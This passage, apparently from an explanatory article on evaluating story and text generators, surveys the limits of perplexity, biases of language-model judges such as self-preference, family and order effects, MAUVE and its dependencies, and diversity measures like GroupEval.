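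Using the same scoring model, text length and panel of readers could remove some of these differences. Perplexity still wouldn't identify creative text, because it responds to unusual wording whether or not the wording fits. A repetitive loop and the line "Even when you're here, you're not here" can both have low perplexity, while *Finnegans Wake* and random letters can both have high perplexity.

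## Replacements for perplexity and the biases they keep

Parupudi's Confidence Score and HUSE still use token probabilities, and the Confidence Score still favours likely tokens. Other replacements drop perplexity's formula. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, and diversity checks measure how much the texts in a set differ from one another.

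### Judges and predictable answers

When a language model judges text, its ratings do not have to follow the probabilities it assigns to that text. In the steering experiments, Llama's coherence ratings agreed well with people's, although its perplexities were misleading. But Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges tend to favour text to which they assign low perplexity.

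The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models that wrote the answers also judged the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so Wataoka and colleagues used the human votes as the measure of quality. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they had preferred the other model's. An unbiased judge would agree equally often in both cases, and GPT-4's gap of 52 points was the largest among the eight judges. In one example, people chose a plain list of blue objects, while GPT-4 chose its own list, which opened with a remark that it could not see the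 user's surroundings.

The gap probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of these comparisons, so the few votes against it are likely to include a larger share of mistakes and matters of taste. Even an unbiased judge would disagree with those votes more often.

To test whether predictability explained the preference, Wataoka and colleagues computed each judge's perplexity for both answers, given the question, and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. If predictable answers were simply better, people would favour them as strongly as the judges did. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could compute favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did judges from the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

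Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the win rate at a given perplexity difference was about the same in both groups. They concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text, since every model assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers.

Predictability may not fully explain the judges' preference for their own answers. Perplexities were not available from GPT-4, so the explanation was not tested on the judge with the strongest self-preference. Three of the weaker judges rated their own answers lower than people did, even though they found those answers more predictable. The comparison also does not separate predictability from length. Wang and colleagues found that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, and earlier studies had found that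 judges favour longer answers.

These were answers to users' questions. The closest evidence on stories comes from Tutone and colleagues, whose judge gave higher originality ratings to stories that were more predictable to it.

### Family, language and order

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked whether judges also favour answers from related models. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge rated its own answers. In each comparison, the judge divided one point between two answers.

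Comparing a judge model's scores for its own family's answers with its scores for other families' answers is a misleading measure of bias, because the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.62 points on average and other families' answers 0.46, a gap of 0.16. But the other judges gave Qwen answers 0.544, so the Qwen judge was only about 0.076 more generous than they were. The Yi judge seems unbiased by the first method because Yi's answers were the weakest, but comparing its scores with the other judges' scores also gives a bias of 0.076. All four families' judges favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

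Judges predicted answers from their own model family much better than other answers, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69 compared with −1.38 (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

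They do not interpret the 61 per cent as the share that predictability causes. Adding another variable to this kind of model can shrink a coefficient for technical reasons. Something else, such as shared training data, could make a relative's answers both easier to predict and more appealing. An experiment that varied predictability while holding quality fixed would settle the question, but they did not run one.

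Judges can also favour answers written in a particular language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in English and 14 other languages. When the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English one. Models have seen more English than, say, Yoruba, so differences in perplexity may explain some of this preference. But for M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for many languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. The judge still favoured English when that difference was held equal. Language added the most explanatory power beyond perplexity for languages with little training data.

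Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexities are noisy, because they partly reflect how an answer's phrasing differs from the judge's usual style. To reduce the noise, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's style. Any remaining noise would make perplexity look less important than it is.

Stronger judges also show favouritism. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with trained annotators' scores for 5,364 answers from nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than the human scores justified. The bias was about as large as the difference in average score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could decide which ranks higher. The study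 did not measure perplexity and left out very subjective requests, such as "Tell me a joke", so it is weak evidence about creative writing.

None of these judges ranked answers purely by predictability, as perplexity does. A panel of judges from several model families dilutes each family's favouritism, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Text that is predictable to one model is usually predictable to others. When Amin and colleagues scored the same sets of texts with GPT-2 Large and the much newer Qwen3-8B, the two rankings correlated at 0.98.

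A scorer always gives the same text the same perplexity, but a judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of cases. Random wavering can't explain a rate that high. If a judge has a settled preference and follows it with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. Gemma changed its verdict 78.8 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if it ignored the content and chose the first answer 88 per cent of the time.

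### The averaging argument

Suppose a judge had none of these biases and always agreed with careful readers. Franca and Tong show that its average rating would still be a poor way to compare generators. Let s(x) be any score for a single text x, and let G(x) be the probability that a generator writes x. Then:

average score = sum over all texts of G(x) × s(x) ≤ the highest s(x)

A generator's average score equals the highest possible score only when it always writes a text with that score. For example, suppose one generator writes ten different stories, and readers rate them from 5 to 9 with an average of 7. A second generator always writes the story rated 9. Its average is 9, so it ranks higher, although it is no use to a reader who wants a second story.

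Generative perplexity is one case of this, where s(x) is the log-probability under the scorer. The argument also applies to LLM judges and human experts. It covers pairwise contests too, because a text's chance of beating a fixed set of opponents is a score for that text. In Franca and Tong's comparison of diffusion models, ratings from their most decisive judge, Nemotron, tended to rise as the generators' output became less varied.

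Adding a second score for each text does not solve the problem. Amin and colleagues proved that a generator that produces at most two distinct texts can reach any best possible trade-off between two such scores. As in Jiang and colleagues' proof, each text is a point on a plot of the two scores, and a generator's averages lie on or inside the outline that joins the outermost points. The best trade-offs lie on the outline, and a generator can reach any point on one of its edges by mixing the two texts at the ends. A longer rubric barely helps, because by the same geometry eleven texts are enough for any best trade-off among eleven scores.

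A developer who trains a generator to raise its average rating can succeed with one that repeats a few good texts. This repetition matters only to someone judging the generator, not to a person who needs one good story.

### How MAUVE works

To notice what a generator leaves out, a measure has to look at many texts together. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, distinguished two kinds of error. A generator can write texts that people would not write, or it can fail to write texts that people would. Perplexity under a fixed scorer responds only to the first kind. MAUVE combines both in one number, as follows:

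1. Collect a few thousand human texts and a few thousand generated ones.
2. Run each text through GPT-2 Large and keep the list of numbers by which the model represents it internally. These are the features.
3. Pool all the features and sort them into clusters of similar texts with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm. The default in the paper is 500 clusters.
4. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts falls in each cluster. Call these two sets of shares P and G.
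5. Blend P and G in every proportion. For each blend R, calculate KL(G‖R), which measures the first kind of error, and KL(P‖R), which measures the second.
6. Convert each divergence to a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−5 × divergence), and plot each pair of numbers as a point. The points form the divergence curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

The blends are necessary because KL(P‖G), the direct comparison, is infinite if a cluster contains human texts but no generated ones. Every blend contains both kinds of text, so its divergences stay finite.

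Suppose there are only two clusters, news reports and poems. People (P) write equal numbers of each, and the generator (G) writes only news. An equal blend of the two distributions (R) is 75 per cent news and 25 per cent poems. KL(G‖R) is 0.288 and KL(P‖R) is 0.144, which become 0.24 and 0.49 after scaling. The area under the whole curve is about 0.28, while a generator that wrote equal numbers of both would score 1. Perplexity ranked a similar pair of generators in the opposite order.

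On continuations of web text by GPT-2, greedy decoding scored 0.02 on MAUVE, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94, which fits the usual view of their quality. Pillutla and colleagues also built a decoder that writes random tokens for the first 15 per cent of a text, then chooses tokens to bring the text's perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. Its output came within 0.05 of the human perplexity but scored only 0.06 on MAUVE.

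They then had 214 crowdworkers compare continuations from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the workers' preferences. Perplexity here means the distance from the perplexity of human text, which is fairer than treating lower perplexity as better.

| What the workers judged | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| More like human writing | 0.952 | 0.810 |
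| More sensible | 0.857 | 0.738 |
| More interesting | 0.810 | 0.643 |

With only eight combinations, a correlation of 0.952 means that MAUVE's ranking matched the workers' except that two pairs of neighbours were swapped. MAUVE agreed least with the workers on how interesting the text was, the judgment closest to creativity.

### What MAUVE depends on

MAUVE needs a large set of human texts as a reference, and the choice of that set determines what counts as good. A generator of fairy tales would score badly against a set of crime stories even if its tales were excellent. A new kind of story would fall in clusters with few human texts, and MAUVE would count that as an error, so it does not correct perplexity's bias against novelty. A model that copied human stories from the same collection that were left out of the reference set would score about as well as fresh human writing.

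MAUVE also depends on the model that supplies its features. Pillutla and colleagues call it highly robust to this choice because replacing GPT-2 Large with RoBERTa left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.993. But they were comparing very different generators, from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling. Franca and Tong tested four measures, including MAUVE, with features from five models. With the same features, the four measures gave nearly identical rankings, with an average correlation of 0.970. Changing the features moved one diffusion model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

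Other studies show which features work and what they miss. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results when the features are counts of word sequences or a model's probabilities for the text. According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes. Overlooking surface detail may be why MAUVE ranks strong models well, but it could also hide differences in style. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, reports that replacing tokens at the start of a text with random ones does not affect MAUVE. The features come from the model's state at the last token, which probably reflects the end of the text more than its beginning, so a story with a garbled opening could score well.

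MAUVE scores also depend on the number of texts. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that the gap between the best and worst shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. One model, Duo, ranked fourth with 128 texts and eighth with 1,024. *SOL* finds that the score still had not settled at 5,000 texts with the usual one cluster for every ten texts. MAUVE scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same number of texts.

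Franca and Tong propose Jeffreys coding divergence, a measure that needs no neural features. They fit one compression program to human texts and another to generated texts, then count the extra bits each program needs for texts of the other kind. The program for human text needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's output, which therefore looks locally like human writing. The program for ELF-M's output needed 0.181 extra bits per byte for human text, which suggests that ELF-M leaves out much of what people write. Both programs use at most the previous two and a half bytes, or about two letters, so the measure can't assess plot.

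### Checks for variety

Diversity checks need no human texts for comparison, but each measures only one kind of variety. Self-BLEU, for example, would detect a generator that reuses sentences but could miss one that tells the same story each time in different words.

Position-wise entropy is the entropy of the tokens that different texts have in the same position, averaged over all positions. It is 0 for the untrained generator Periodic, whose texts are all the same. If Periodic started its list of 400 tokens at a random point each time, any of the 400 could appear in any position, and position-wise entropy would rise to log 400, or 5.99. The generator would still have only 400 possible texts.

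Position-wise entropy also misses copying inside a text, so dividing generative perplexity by its exponential, a simple way to try to correct for lost variety, can still reward repetition. When Franca and Tong tried this, Mirror, which writes 512 random tokens and then repeats them, scored better than every trained diffusion model. The repetition makes the second half easy for the scorer to predict, while each position still looks random across texts.

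GroupEval, the method by which Amin and colleagues judged diffusion models' outputs in groups of eight, looks for variety of meaning. A change of topic or purpose puts an output in a new category, but a paraphrase does not. The diversity score is:

diversity = 10 × (usable outputs / 8) × (entropy of the categories / log 8)

A set of eight different stories scores 10, and a set of eight versions of one story scores 0. A set of two stories, each repeated four times, scores 3.33, as does a set of four different stories and four unusable outputs. A separate quality score covers readability, coherence, substance and freedom from repetition or corruption.

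Of these checks, GroupEval comes closest to measuring what a reader of many stories would notice, but a group of eight can miss repetition. If a model drew equally often on 50 plots, about 55 per cent of groups of eight would contain no repeated plot and could get full marks. The scores also depend on the judge, and Amin and colleagues say the scores still need fuller validation against human readers. The rubric has no criterion for originality, and a varied group can consist entirely of ordinary stories.

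### What to use for generators and for single stories

Franca and Tong recommend reporting two groups of measures together. The first group consists of a judge's ratings from pairwise comparisons, plus unigram entropy and position-wise entropy to detect collapse. The second group compares the generated set with human text using four measures based on different features. MAUVE uses GPT-2's internal representation, while Gradient Moment compares how GPT-2's parameters would need to change to fit each set. Energy distance uses hand-made features, such as how a text handles people and places, and Jeffreys coding divergence uses the compression programs. A model that scores well with the judge but badly on the second group has probably become repetitive.

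Franca and Tong prefer a judge to perplexity because a judge rates quality directly, which removes one of the two proxies perplexity relies on. Nemotron declared a tie in 22 per cent of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano in 58 per cent, and a judge that seldom picks a winner can't tell models apart. They therefore report each judge separately instead of averaging them. They also suggest testing any new metric on untrained generators like theirs, which it should rank last.

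Most of this is useful only to someone comparing generators:

| Measure | What it needs | Useful for one story? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The story, and preferably another to compare it with | Yes |
| Unigram entropy | One text | Only to detect loops |
| Self-BLEU, position-wise entropy | Many generated texts | No |
| GroupEval diversity | Groups of generated texts | No |
| MAUVE and the other comparisons with human text | Many generated texts and many human ones | No |

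Someone grading a single story has to rely on a language-model judge, and these judges agree only moderately with careful readers. Awuni and colleagues found that judges matched the consensus of two language-technology researchers on 57.1 per cent of pairs, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1 per cent. In *Play Favorites*, the rank correlation between judges and trained annotators exceeded 0.4 only for qualities on which the annotators agreed more with each other, such as helpfulness and completeness. Those texts were mostly answers to questions and instructions. On stories, Tutone and colleagues' judge agreed only weakly about creativity with readers, who were volunteers rather than experts.

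It helps to use a judge from a different model family than the writer and to show it each pair in both orders. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also propose estimating a judge's bias from a sample that people have scored, then subtracting it from the judge's other ratings. The same method could in principle correct a preference for predictable stories, with the judge's own perplexity as an extra variable. It would need expert ratings for a sample of stories, and it would remove only the judge's average bias, so the rating of any one story could still be wrong.
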